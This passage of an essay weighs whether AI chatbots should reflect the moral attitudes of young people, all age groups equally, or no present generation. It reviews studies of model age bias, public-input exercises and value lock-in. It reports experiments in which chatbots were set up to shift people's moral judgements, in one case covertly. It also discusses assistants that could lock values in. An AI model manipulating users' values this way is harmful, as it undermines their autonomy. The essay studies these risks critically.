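A more serious problem is that products may have shaped the attitudes young people use to judge them. If a company's chatbot changes its users' values, and the company then trains the next chatbot on those values, the company has partly chosen the standard it claims to follow. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) reports the more general criticism that methods for building human values into technology often assume those values already exist and don't change, whereas values and technology change together.

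In this example with invented figures, users rate how acceptable it is for a chatbot to keep a lonely person talking, on a scale from 0 to 100. Their average rating is 40, but the company releases a chatbot that behaves as if the average were 80. After a year, the users' average has moved a tenth of the way towards the chatbot, to 44. The company then asks users what they think and resets the chatbot to 44. The chatbot now matches its users exactly, but their view is four points closer to the company's first choice than it was before the release. If the company instead moved the chatbot only halfway towards its users each year, while they kept closing a tenth of the gap, the chatbot and the users would both end up at about 47.

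Giving young people more weight can make this worse. If heavy use moved young people to 48 and left an equal number of old people at 40, equal weights would give a target of 44, but counting each young person twice would give 45.3. The same exposure that is supposed to qualify young people as judges would also have let the company influence the result.

Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that people have adjusted to fit the options available to them. The usual illustration is Aesop's fox, who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. If companies have recorded every conversation a teenager has ever had, she may similarly decide that privacy doesn't matter much. Her answer to a questionnaire would be sincere, but it would be poor evidence that she would choose to live this way if she had an alternative.

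### Whether chatbots shift moral judgements

The objection matters more if chatbots can influence moral attitudes, and recent experiments suggest that they can. For *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One argued from deontological principles, which hold that some acts are wrong even when they would produce more good, and the other from utilitarian principles, which hold that the right act is the one with the best overall outcome. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots before judging it again, and two weeks after that they judged all 20 alone again.

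Lyu and colleagues measured utilitarian and deontological inclinations separately. In ten dilemmas, a harmful act leads to the best outcome, so the two kinds of principle conflict. In the other ten, the harmful act does too little good for either kind to justify it. Let I be the share of harmful acts a person rejects in the conflicting dilemmas, and C the share in the others. In the standard version of this method, the utilitarian score is U = C − I and the deontological score is D = I ÷ (1 − U). Someone who rejects six out of ten harmful acts in the conflicting dilemmas and nine out of ten in the others has a utilitarian score of 0.3 and a deontological score of about 0.86.

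Each chatbot raised participants' scores for its own principles and left the other score roughly unchanged. Immediately after the conversations, the two groups differed by about 0.9 standard deviations on the deontological score and 1.0 on the utilitarian one. Two weeks later, the differences were about 0.5 and 0.7. But participants judged the same dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered good arguments about particular cases without changing their general outlook.

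A second experiment, with 274 Americans, added a group that used no chatbot. Participants who used a chatbot again shifted towards its principles. In the deontological group, the shift was associated with less willingness to vote for 11 new policies, from legal assisted dying to gun restrictions, though the chatbots had not been set up to discuss policy. This link is less certain than the effect on the scores, because Lyu and colleagues assigned the chatbots at random but could not do the same with participants' moral inclinations.

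Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, studied 53 people in Hong Kong with an average age of 23. Participants used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed badly. A chatbot then tried to raise ratings below five and lower ratings above five, without telling participants it was doing so. The low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on average, and the high ones fell from 7.5 to 7.0. Both changes were still present about two weeks later.

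That pattern calls for some caution, because extreme answers tend to drift towards the middle when people answer twice. The control scenarios, which participants discussed with a neutral chatbot, already had average ratings near the middle, so they would not reveal such drift. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. Because participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, the researchers also infer that participants didn't notice the persuasion, but this evidence is indirect at best.

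Young people may not be the easiest to persuade. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) compared 56 Japanese students aged 19 to 28 with 74 people aged 65 to 83. Participants said whether it was appropriate to kill one person to save five, first by diverting a trolley and then by pushing a man off a footbridge. They read ChatGPT's argument against each of their answers. About 32% reversed their judgement on the diversion and 37% on the push. Older people changed their ratings significantly more than the students did in the diversion case. The study had no group that read arguments by humans, so it can't show that chatbots are especially persuasive.

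Tamura and colleagues also found that previous experience with chatbots did not predict who would change their mind. This is one small, exploratory study, but it does not support the idea that digital natives have learned to resist chatbots' influence. So young people could be no more suggestible than older people in any one conversation and still absorb more of a chatbot's values because they use it more.

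In all three studies, researchers had chatbots argue for a particular side, which ordinary chatbots do less often, so a typical conversation probably changes people's views less. But over several years people have far more conversations with chatbots than any participant had, and the longest follow-up was about two weeks. We don't know whether small effects add up or fade.

### Telling learning from distortion

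Defenders of the digital native argument can reply that something shaped every generation's values. Parents, churches, schools and television shaped those of today's 70-year-olds, and nobody thinks this disqualifies them. They are right that no age group has untouched values, and a belief can be true whatever caused it. But the circularity objection applies only when people judge a party by a standard they learned from it. A church that taught its members obedience and then cited their obedience as proof of its authority would face the same objection.

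We can call a change of attitude learning if it came from finding out something true, or from a real change in the problem an old rule addressed. Attitudes to premarital sex after the pill are a fairly good example, because the risk of pregnancy fell and people who preferred to wait still could. Changed expectations about work email look less like learning. Danaher and Sætra describe how internet-connected phones led many workplaces to expect prompt replies at all hours. An employee who comes to think this reasonable may just have got used to having no choice. Some countries now restrict such demands by law, so researchers could check whether employees there still find them reasonable once they can switch their phones off.

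Developers could run similar checks on attitudes to chatbots. They could pay randomly chosen users to stop using one for six months and then ask them again what a chatbot should do. They could also tell users how the company had designed the chatbot to influence them, and see who changed their mind. An attitude that stayed the same through both checks would be more likely to be something the user had learned.

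Who benefits from an attitude also matters. If heavy users approve of a chatbot that keeps them talking, using it may have caused that approval. Use of the chatbot is much less likely to explain their complaints, since few companies would train customers to dislike their product, though other influences, such as news coverage, could. A developer therefore has more reason to trust young people's experience when they object to the technology they grew up with than when they are content with it.

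## Equal weight for every age group, and which ages present AI systems resemble

Anyone who rejects both arguments for favouring the young can instead give every age group equal weight. Iason Gabriel's 2020 paper on AI and values offers a reason to do so. Gabriel argues that people disagree about morality and will probably go on disagreeing, so a developer that tried to pick the group with the best morals would be imposing that group's views on everyone else. He concludes that developers should look for principles for AI that people with different moral beliefs can all accept as fair.

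Gabriel's argument isn't specifically about age, and its implications for age depend on how we look for fair principles. One way is to look for principles that people already share, even if for different reasons, as believers and atheists may both support human rights. This would settle some questions without weighting age groups. For example, majorities of every age group in YouGov's poll opposed chatbots recommending how to vote.

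Gabriel also discusses the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing who they will be. Someone who didn't know whether they would be 20 or 80 when a chatbot came out would be wary of a rule that discounted the old. But they might accept extra votes for the young, to reduce the risk of living with a bad decision for decades. So the veil supports equal concern for people of every age, but it supports equal votes only if the decision won't last very long.

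Voting is another option. Equal votes have an advantage, because unequal weights need a justification that the people given less weight could accept. A 75-year-old, for example, has little reason to accept that a 20-year-old's opinion on whether a chatbot may tell white lies should count three times as much as hers.

A fair procedure can still give a wrong answer. If developers had built a chatbot in 1900 and given every adult an equal say, it would almost certainly have condemned homosexuality. Gabriel argues that people who can't agree on which answers are wrong still need terms for sharing a system, but this argument doesn't rule out such a result.

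### Equal people or equal groups

"Equal weight" could mean that each person counts equally or that each age group does. In the invented example of a chatbot that compares election candidates, approval was 47.5% when each adult counted equally and 48.3% when each age group did, which gives the young more weight because they were a slightly smaller group.

The difference is small here, but a more serious problem with weighting age groups equally is that each person's influence depends on how the groups are drawn. Researchers often divide adults into groups such as 18–24 and 65 and over. The younger group covers seven birth years and the older one about thirty, so equal group weights would give most 20-year-olds far more say than most 70-year-olds. Moving the boundary from 24 to 29 would also change people's weights. Giving each person equal weight avoids this problem.

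The people who answer surveys or rate chatbots seldom match the population, so their responses need some correction. If people over 65 are 20% of adults but only 5% of a developer's raters, the developer can multiply each of their ratings by four and everyone else's by about 0.84. However, this gives a few people's quirks a lot of influence, and it can't correct for an age group in which nobody took part.

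### What older users could lose

A chatbot's values can affect its output even when nobody asks it a moral question. Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026), in *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, describe tests they ran in 2021 on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-3, before the company had done much to adjust its values. They asked the model to summarise texts with clear moral commitments. It recast Australia's firearm policy as a threat to liberty, and turned Simone de Beauvoir's feminist criticism into dating advice. If a chatbot similarly changed the values expressed in a letter from an 80-year-old's church, she might not notice.

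Liu, Maturi and colleagues (2024), in *The Generation Gap*, suggest other ways in which a chatbot with young people's values could harm older users. Older people tend to trust established organisations more, so they may be more likely to believe an authoritative-sounding chatbot when it invents something. A chatbot may also treat their traditional beliefs with less respect, or put them off by assuming that everyone is comfortable with new technology. Liu and colleagues say these harms need further validation, and their study included no conversations with older users.

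Giving every age group equal weight would also make up for older people using chatbots less. A developer that learned only from its users might build a product that gave older people even less reason to start using it.

### How developers have asked the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, made an early attempt to base a chatbot's rules on public opinion. About 1,000 American adults, chosen to resemble the population in age, gender, income and region, proposed rules and voted on one another's proposals. Software called Polis sorted them into opinion groups by how they voted, and Anthropic favoured proposals with support in every group. It then trained one small model on the public's principles and another on its own constitution. The two sets of principles shared about half their ideas. The models did about equally well on tests of language and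 mathematics, and the one trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on a standard test.

In early 2025 OpenAI said that around 1,000 people had been reviewing its models' behaviour and proposed rules in pilot studies, and that it wanted much broader public input. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reported on a larger effort to compare public views with its Model Spec. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, all of whom could read English and a third of whom lived in the United States. OpenAI describes the participants as widely spread in age, but this does not mean that each age group counted in proportion to its size.

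Each participant saw between 5 and 20 requests to a chatbot on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. Participants did not read the Model Spec. OpenAI then had a language model rank the same answers according to the Spec, and looked for differences between the two rankings. Either another language model or a researcher proposed changes to the Spec that would reduce these differences, and OpenAI's internal reviewers made the final decisions.

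On average, participants agreed with the model's reading of the Spec about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the proposed changes, deferred others, and set others aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. The exercise changed the document that guides OpenAI's models, but would affect the models themselves only through later training.

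An average of 80% could hide a large difference between age groups. If a tenth of participants were over 65 and agreed with the Spec 62% of the time, while everyone else agreed 82% of the time, the average would still be 80%. The average may also overstate agreement, because OpenAI had already trained the model that interpreted the Spec on human preference data. OpenAI acknowledges that this training probably influenced the model's rankings.

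*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) published more of the same participants' views. Besides ranking answers, participants had rated criteria for a good answer from −10 (the chatbot should avoid this) to +10 (it should do this), and could add their own. After cleaning, the data covered 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria. To score a new answer, Hitzig and colleagues multiply each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, then add up the results for the criteria the answer meets. A criterion rated +8 by 16 people contributes 8 × 2 = 16 points, and one rated +8 by a single person contributes 8. This gives unusual views much more influence than simply counting votes would.

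Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores on new answers, with 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones. When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, versus the 50% expected by chance. But each request had only about 17 participants, which is too few to learn much about age. Dividing them equally among six age groups would put fewer than three people in each. To learn how 70-year-olds think a chatbot should discuss euthanasia, a developer would need to ask many more of them the same question.

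According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company is still investing in this kind of public feedback.

### A test of which ages models resemble

Even if a developer consults every age group equally, its models may still resemble some age groups more than others. Liu and colleagues tested this with the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, which polled about 94,000 people worldwide on subjects from religion and migration to corruption and happiness. They put 249 of its questions to six language models: two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B, Vicuna, FLAN-T5 and FLAN-UL2. Because small changes in wording can change a model's answer, they asked each question in eight ways and averaged the results.

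They divided the human respondents into six age groups in each of 62 countries, which made 372 groups. For each of the survey's thirteen categories of values, every group had a list of average answers, and so did each model. Liu and colleagues used a standard statistical method, principal component analysis, to reduce each list to three numbers that preserved most of the variation between lists. The distance between a model and an age group is then the ordinary distance between two points in space:

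d = √[(x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)² + (z₁ − z₂)²]

Within each country, they ranked the six age groups by distance from the model, from 1 (closest) to 6 (furthest). The trend coefficient is the slope of the best-fit straight line through these ranks, going from the youngest group to the oldest. It is +1 if each older group is further from the model than the last, and −1 if each is closer.

| Age group | 18–24 | 25–34 | 35–44 | 45–54 | 55–64 | 65+ |
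|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by closeness to the model | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 5 |

The trend coefficient here is about 0.89, so the model leans strongly young although the very youngest group is not the closest.

In the United States, the models generally resembled younger people more than older people. The same was true in most categories in China, though happiness and well-being was an exception. Liu and colleagues tested 78 trends, one for each of six models in each of thirteen categories. In 46 of them, the chance of so clear a trend arising by luck was below 10%. Luck alone would produce about eight such trends. All six models showed one on ethical values, a category that includes whether abortion is ever justifiable, and on perceptions of security.

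The lean was less evident in Ethiopia and Nigeria, and Liu and colleagues leave this for future research. One possible explanation is that models trained mostly on English text differ greatly from Ethiopians of every age, so which age group they most resemble is partly due to chance.

Ranks also don't show how large the differences are. Distances of 2.00, 2.01, 2.02, 2.03, 2.04 and 2.05 give a trend coefficient of +1, and so do distances of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. Liu and colleagues reply, correctly, that the age groups' answers differ significantly from each other, but with thousands of respondents even a small difference can be statistically significant. The study is good evidence that these models' answers were closer to those of younger people in the United States than to those of older people, but weak evidence of how much closer.

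Some of the models' answers were far from those of every age group. Liu and colleagues suspect that preference training pushes models towards extreme positions that few people of any age hold, such as a very firm atheism. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that several models were more progressive on abortion than the world average, and especially more so than men. If a model is more secular than almost everybody, the youngest group may be closest to it simply because that group is the least religious. Young people would then have little reason to think that the model represented their views.

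Liu and colleagues also told ChatGPT to answer as someone of a particular age from a particular country. For Americans, this brought no improvement in eight of the thirteen categories. It did work for a question about radio news, where ChatGPT correctly reported that older people listen more. But listening to radio news is a habit, and a model could report it correctly without representing anyone's moral attitudes.

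A separate American study supports the main result. According to *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026), Santurkar and colleagues found in 2023 that people aged 65 and over were among the groups that models' default answers represented least well.

### Newer models

All of those models are now old. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) tested ten newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They compared the models' answers with those of 50,116 people in the 2023–24 round of the European Social Survey, which covers people aged 15 and over in 29 European countries and Israel. The questions were about trust, climate change, equality between men and women, gay and lesbian people, and personal values.

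To score a single question, they divide the gap between the person's answer and the model's by the number of possible answers, then subtract the result from 1. If someone chooses 2 on a five-point scale and the model chooses 4, the score is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. Each person's score for a model is the average over all the questions.

The general lean towards the young did not reappear. On average, the models fitted the youngest and oldest generations worse than the population as a whole, but whether the fit was closer for young or old people depended mainly on the model. Age also mattered less than country. The average scores of Swedes and Bulgarians differed by 0.09, more than those of any two generations, income groups or religious groups.

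This doesn't show that newer models have lost a lean that older ones had. Liu and colleagues' clearest results were for the United States and China, and Wightman and colleagues studied neither. The two teams also asked different questions and measured closeness differently. To find out, researchers would have to ask current models Liu and colleagues' questions and compare the answers with those of the same American respondents.

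A high score doesn't always mean good representation. On a five-point scale, a model that always chooses the midpoint never scores below 0.6 with any respondent. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, the two models with the highest average scores, both tended to choose the midpoint. Wightman and colleagues found that people's tendency to give extreme answers doesn't explain their main results, but they think it may have affected the results for these two models. They also left out eight questions that at least one model always refused to answer. Most were about controversial subjects or particular institutions, on which a developer would most like to know whom its model resembles.

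*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) warns more generally against treating a high representativeness score as proof that a model is aligned with people. A chatbot may pick the average answer on a questionnaire and still take sides when a user asks it for advice.

### Where a lean could come from

Young raters are an obvious possible reason for the resemblance. In 2022, OpenAI published figures on the raters for InstructGPT, one of the first models to go through the modern kind of preference training. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, 14 were under 35 and none was 65 or over. That sample is too small to tell us much about the industry, and the figures don't show who rates models now. But they show that a developer could train an influential model without hearing from anyone of retirement age.

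Raters can't be the whole explanation, because FLAN-T5 and FLAN-UL2 learned from collections of written tasks without preference training, and Liu and colleagues describe the lean as general across their models. Training text could also contribute. Johnson and colleagues note that money, literacy, education, disability and location affect who writes on the internet, and that more than 93% of GPT-3's training data was in English. If young people write more of what is online, their attitudes will be more common there. But the training text also includes old books, whose authors were mostly born long before today's pensioners.

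Wightman and colleagues' results suggest that the explanation based on online text is too simple. People who spent the most time online had relatively high scores, as we would expect if they had written more of the training text. But so did people who spent little or no time online, and nobody has yet explained why.

Developers' written principles might also affect which age groups a model resembles. Wightman and colleagues point out that most models either refuse questions about gay and lesbian people and gender equality or answer in favour of equal rights. Younger people tend to accept gay and lesbian people more readily, so a model trained not to discriminate would resemble younger people even if none of them had rated its answers. Removing that resemblance would mean making the model's answers less supportive of equal treatment. Supporters of equal weight therefore have to say whether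 basic rights should depend on a vote. Gabriel's approach suggests that basic rights need not depend on one, because people who disagree about many things may still endorse them as fair terms for living together.

### Leaving out children

Giving every age group equal weight usually means including only adults. Anthropic's exercise was for adults, and the youngest group in Liu and colleagues' analysis began at 18. But the idea of equal weight doesn't itself justify excluding people under 18. If disagreement is a reason to include a 19-year-old and an 89-year-old on the same terms, it is also a reason to include a 16-year-old, unless we think she lacks some ability that voting requires.

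Supporters can reply that a child excluded at 12 will have an equal say at 18, whereas a rule that excluded women or an ethnic minority would exclude them for life. This reply works if developers consult the public every few years, but not for a lasting decision made before the child turns 18.

They can also distinguish children's interests from their moral judgements. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced principles, based on developmental science, for how ChatGPT should treat users under 18. Such principles can protect teenagers without giving them a say in the model's values. But surveys can include people under 18, and the European Social Survey interviews people from age 15.

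### What an average hides

A minority whose votes count equally can still be outvoted every time. Hitzig and colleagues made a short version of their data by keeping up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each request, and they acknowledge that this version often reflects the biases of the participants' dominant views. In one example, a parent asks for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". Under the short list, the chatbot should keep a neutral tone without giving personal opinions, and affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. A parent with traditional religious beliefs would be unlikely to consider the second instruction neutral. If such parents are more common among older people, counting everyone equally won't stop them from being outvoted.

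Wightman and colleagues warn that a single profile of a country's majority values ignores minority views, including those of people no standard category identifies. Weighting by age wouldn't necessarily fix this, since it could give 70-year-olds their exact share of influence and still ignore those who disagree with most people their age.

One remedy could draw on Polis, the method behind Anthropic's exercise, which can score a proposal by multiplying its approval rates in different opinion groups. If 90% of a large group and 30% of a small one support a proposal, it scores 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. A proposal with 60% support in both groups scores 0.36 and ranks higher, although the first would get more votes overall. Developers could score principles this way across age groups, which would favour those that both young and old find acceptable. However, a small group could then block almost anything,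 including protections that other people badly need.

When people disagree about a subject, developers can also look for agreement about how a chatbot should discuss it. Hitzig and colleagues' participants considered a request about whether a universal basic income would help the American economy. The short list of criteria includes evidence from real trials and a thorough account of both sides, so that users can reach their own conclusions. Supporters and opponents of the policy could both accept these criteria. The same approach would satisfy fewer people on questions such as euthanasia, where some think presenting both sides is already a concession.

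### Adapting answers to a user's age

Developers could avoid some of these conflicts by giving different users different answers. OpenAI says that no single set of behaviours will suit everyone and that it invests in personalisation, but that a model's defaults remain powerful. A chatbot that knew a user's age might give the answer that people of that age prefer.

Age is a poor guide to any one person's moral attitudes. In the invented example, 65% of the young and 35% of the old approved of a chatbot that compares candidates. A chatbot that guessed each user's view from their age would be wrong about 35% of each group. When most people in every age group hold the same view, as in YouGov's poll on voting advice, knowing a user's age wouldn't improve the guess.

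Models may also have mistaken ideas about what people of a given age think. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) warns that a model asked to answer as a broad demographic group may produce a caricature. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) found a similar problem with nationality. Three recent models gave advice on personal dilemmas for people in ten countries, and their advice for Japan fitted traditional stereotypes better than the values Japanese people now report in surveys. A chatbot that assumed all 75-year-olds were devout and afraid of computers would make a similar mistake. It could even get the population's average right while misjudging how attitudes vary with age. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* points out that an accurate average doesn't guarantee an accurate relationship with any demographic trait.

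Liu and colleagues recommend that chatbots adapt to what the user does. If a user seems confused, the chatbot can explain more fully and avoid new slang, whether the user is 25 or 85. This changes how it explains things but not its moral judgements. A user who wants advice that fits her religious beliefs can tell the chatbot what they are, so it doesn't have to guess them from her age.

Personalisation can't settle every conflict, because some systems have to treat everyone alike. Wightman and colleagues note that developers also build language models into content moderation, where users may not know a model is involved. A model used to remove posts from a website has to apply one standard to readers of all ages, and somebody still has to decide whose views it should reflect.

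## Following no generation's present attitudes

Giving all generations equal weight and giving the young extra weight are both ways of combining present attitudes. The third position rejects that starting point. Every past generation held some moral views that we now think are badly wrong, so we probably hold some badly mistaken views too. An AI system fixed to present attitudes would preserve our mistakes, and reweighting the age groups could not correct a mistake that all of them make.

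In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) gives segregated buses as one example of a past practice that now looks barbaric. People still alive can remember when Black Americans had to sit at the back. He asks whether we will look like barbarians too, and suggests that our successors might be shocked that, among other things, we kept chimpanzees in cages and sent children to school.

A sceptic can object that we judge the past by our own standards, so any change that led to our views will look like the correction of an error. But the third position doesn't depend on a confident answer about whether moral change has been progress. It requires only that some of our views are wrong, which we could also infer from how much people alive today disagree. However, we can know that some of our views are wrong without knowing which ones.

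### How AI could lock values in

Value lock-in, in which one set of values becomes very hard to change, could come about without anyone wanting it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, describe a mathematical model of people who each have a personal AI assistant. Let V be the user's values, M the assistant's picture of those values, and E the values that would suit current conditions best. In the simplest version:

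rate of change of V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

rate of change of M = λ(V − M)

Here α is the strength of the assistant's influence, w is how fast the user learns from experience, and λ is how fast the assistant updates its picture of the user. Because that picture is always a little out of date, the assistant pulls the user back towards their past.

If conditions change at a steady speed v, the user's values end up behind them by v(α + λ) ÷ (λw). With the default settings (α and λ both 0.1, w 0.05), that lag is 40 steps' worth of change, compared with 20 if the assistant had no influence. An assistant that updated five times as fast would reduce it to 24 steps. In this version, the user's values keep changing as fast as conditions do instead of freezing, but they stay further behind than they would without the assistant's influence.

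A sudden, large change is more dangerous. In one simulation, users whose assistants had little influence soon adapted, while users with influential assistants stayed badly adapted. The second group also kept using their assistants heavily, because people in the model judge an assistant by how well it agrees with them. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. They add that if institutions follow public opinion, slower change in people's values will also mean slower change in institutions.

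The model is not evidence about real users. It also assumes that one set of values suits each period best, so falling behind is a loss by definition. Someone who thinks society's values are getting worse would welcome the delay.

False beliefs could become fixed in a similar way. If a chatbot learns an opinion from its users and repeats it to them, they may take this as independent confirmation and so count their own evidence twice. According to a theorem in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), such a loop leaves the whole group permanently confident of something false if trust is strong enough to amplify it. In an example with 101 participants, this happens whenever the people and the AI discount each other's stated beliefs by less than a factor of ten. Other forces work against lock-in, and how they interact with the loop is an open question.

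People could also use AI to lock values in deliberately. Some writers on AI worry about closed communities that want their children to share their beliefs. Parents there now have to vet books, find suitable teachers and monitor friendships, and their children may still meet other ideas or grow up with poor job prospects. An AI system could write the books, teach the lessons and read every message. If AI also made paid work unnecessary, isolation would harm the children less. If medicine greatly extended people's lives, the elders who made the rules might never give up control.

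All of this is speculative, but it raises a problem for developers who hope to avoid lock-in by keeping their own moral views out of their systems. An assistant that did whatever parents asked would help those who wanted to isolate their children.

### Aiming at idealised values

One way to avoid copying present attitudes is to aim at what people would want if they were better informed and had thought for longer. Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is actually in box B. Fred decides to take box A, but in a sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls that want his volition.

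Coherent extrapolated volition extends the idea to all of humanity. A very capable AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. It would then act where these idealised wishes agreed.

The AI would weigh how strong and clear people's preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so a weak, confused preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. It would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, and it would be more cautious about wishes that present-day people would struggle to understand. Partway through the essay, Yudkowsky questions building in such rules, because they might make it too hard to move on from the programmers' first attempt. He wants the process to be able to replace itself with whatever people would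 prefer on reflection.

Following no generation's present attitudes is attractive because some differences between age groups might disappear with better evidence. Suppose that most young people think a chatbot should keep a 15-year-old's secrets from her parents, and most old people think it should tell them. If they disagree about whether teenagers would then stop asking for help, better evidence could settle the matter, and nobody would need to decide how much weight to give each age group. Evidence might not help if they disagree about how much a teenager's privacy is worth.

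Nobody knows how to carry out the full extrapolation. Yudkowsky himself allowed that the technical problem might be too hard, or even ill-defined.

### Learning how values change

A developer could instead study how moral attitudes have changed and train AI systems to keep up with the changes or anticipate them. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, call this progress alignment and offer tests for it. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from the thirteenth century to the twenty-first, including books, newspapers and legal documents. To represent the people of each of these nine centuries, they trained two versions of Meta's Llama 3, one small and one large, on that century's texts, producing 18 models in total.

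To compare values, they drew up 5,104 questions, including moral dilemmas and questionnaire items, and condensed each model's answers into 19 numbers. They set three tasks:

- **Follow:** an AI system sees the preferences of each century in turn and has to match them.
- **Predict:** it sees the same preferences, but scores more for being close to the values of later centuries.
- **Coevolve:** the system's answers also change the simulated people, because the researchers train the historical model on them. The score depends on how close those people come to later values.

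The simplest method was to retrain the system on each century's current preferences, and the alternative was to extrapolate from past changes. In a made-up example, 20%, 30% and then 45% of people approve of something in successive centuries. A straight line through the last two points predicts 60% for the next century, while a curve that continues the acceleration predicts 65%. Qiu and colleagues applied this kind of arithmetic to preferences between pairs of answers, using the straight line to look one century ahead and the curve to look two centuries ahead.

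They tried each method with two kinds of preference training. RLHF first trains a separate model to predict raters' preferences, while DPO learns from the preferences directly. The table gives the best score for each combination. Higher scores are better, and scores can be compared only within a task.

| Method | Follow (RLHF / DPO) | Predict (RLHF / DPO) | Coevolve (RLHF / DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
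| Retrain on current preferences | 4.3 / 7.0 | 23.3 / 31.7 | 38.6 / 36.7 |
| Extrapolate along a straight line | 6.2 / 6.9 | 27.2 / 31.3 | failed / 36.5 |
| Extrapolate along a curve | 6.8 / 6.7 | 29.5 / 30.1 | failed / 39.0 |

The failures came from training that destroyed the system's ability to follow instructions. With RLHF, extrapolation did better than retraining at both following and predicting. With DPO, retraining did slightly better at both, even though extrapolation is meant for prediction. The curve narrowly scored highest on the coevolution task. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory and far from conclusive.

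Their historical models are also imperfect stand-ins. Nearly all the documents are in English, and the researchers acknowledge that the models have a limited ability to reflect historical trends in values. A century spans about four generations, so the tests can't show whether today's 20-year-olds are a better guide to the future than today's 70-year-olds. Surveys that repeat the same questions every few years allow a finer test of forecasting.

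A deeper problem with the scoring is that a system would earn credit for anticipating a change for the worse. Qiu and colleagues wanted to avoid building in their own view of which direction is progress, so the predicting and coevolving tasks reward closeness to the attitudes of later centuries, whatever those attitudes were.

Tomašev and colleagues later proposed adaptive alignment, a different way for AI to keep up. When a user's values fit current conditions badly, the assistant reduces its influence and updates its picture of the user faster. In their simulations, this let people recover from a sudden change that would otherwise have trapped them. However, the assistant has to measure the gap between the user's values and the best ones for the conditions. The researchers supplied the best values in the simulation, but in real life people disagree about what they are.

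### Keeping values revisable

Designers can also prepare for change without predicting it. In *Design for value change* (2018), Ibo van de Poel, a professor of ethics and technology at Delft, classified the ways values can change while a technology is in use and proposed technical features for coping with them, chiefly adaptability, flexibility and robustness. For a chatbot, we could take adaptability to mean that the developer can change its behaviour after release, and flexibility to mean that people with different values can use it in different ways. A robust chatbot would behave acceptably even if values changed and nobody updated it.

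Social media companies faced this problem. TU Delft's *How to incorporate changing values in new technology?* describes how the rise of fake news and political polarisation on the platforms made truth and harm prevention important in deciding which messages to allow. Van de Poel worries that companies are now developing generative AI too fast to think about values at all, let alone how they might change.

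A developer taking this approach could give every written principle a review date and record the reasons for adopting it. At each review, it could consult a new sample of the public, including people who were too young to take part last time. Regular reviews would also weaken the argument from stakes, which depends on decisions lasting for decades. However, years of talking to the chatbot could bring people round to its views, so that nobody wanted to revise its principles even though the reviews made it easy to do so.

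### Whether one generation may steer the next

In a 2015 guest post on Eric Schwitzgebel's philosophy blog, Regina Rini asked whether one generation should try to control the moral attitudes of the next. She was thinking of gene editing and the design of institutions, but her arguments apply equally well to developers whose chatbot could influence the morality of children who talk to it every day.

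She points out in favour of steering that if we could make future people more caring or respectful, it seems we morally ought to. Some moral projects, such as ending racism, also take several generations, so it would make sense to give our successors a head start.

Her first argument against it is that we would have to be extremely confident in our attitudes, and on many subjects we can't be. People already disagree about whether sampling and remixing digital media is a kind of theft, and nobody could sensibly settle the ethics of media that won't exist for a century. Our attitudes may also reflect the interests of whoever is powerful now, and the same people would probably control the technology. Finally, future people might resent our influence and be unable to escape it.

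A commenter asked whether teaching moral philosophy also counts as interference. Rini replied that we already accept the effects of education, which are partly unavoidable and comparatively small, but have not yet come to terms with technologies that may be more effective.

C. S. Lewis gave a darker version of the worry in *The Abolition of Man*, which Joe Carlsmith discusses in his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. Lewis argued that power over nature is always power of some people over others, and in particular of earlier generations over later ones. He imagined a generation that learned to decide what all its descendants would value, and he called the few people in charge "the conditioners". Later generations would have wonderful machines, but the conditioners would have decided in advance how people would use those machines.

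Lewis believed in an objective moral law, and he didn't object to a father teaching it to his son if the father believed in it too, because it would bind them both. But he thought that a father who teaches his son that it is noble to die for one's country, merely because such sons are useful, treats him as a farmer treats poultry. The conditioners would be like the second father, because they would no longer regard any moral law as binding on themselves.

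Carlsmith sees a resemblance between the conditioners and the programmers in Yudkowsky's proposal. Even if everyone alive took part in a fair global process, they would be a tiny group compared with all the people it affected. This would be true whether the process weighted participants equally or by age.

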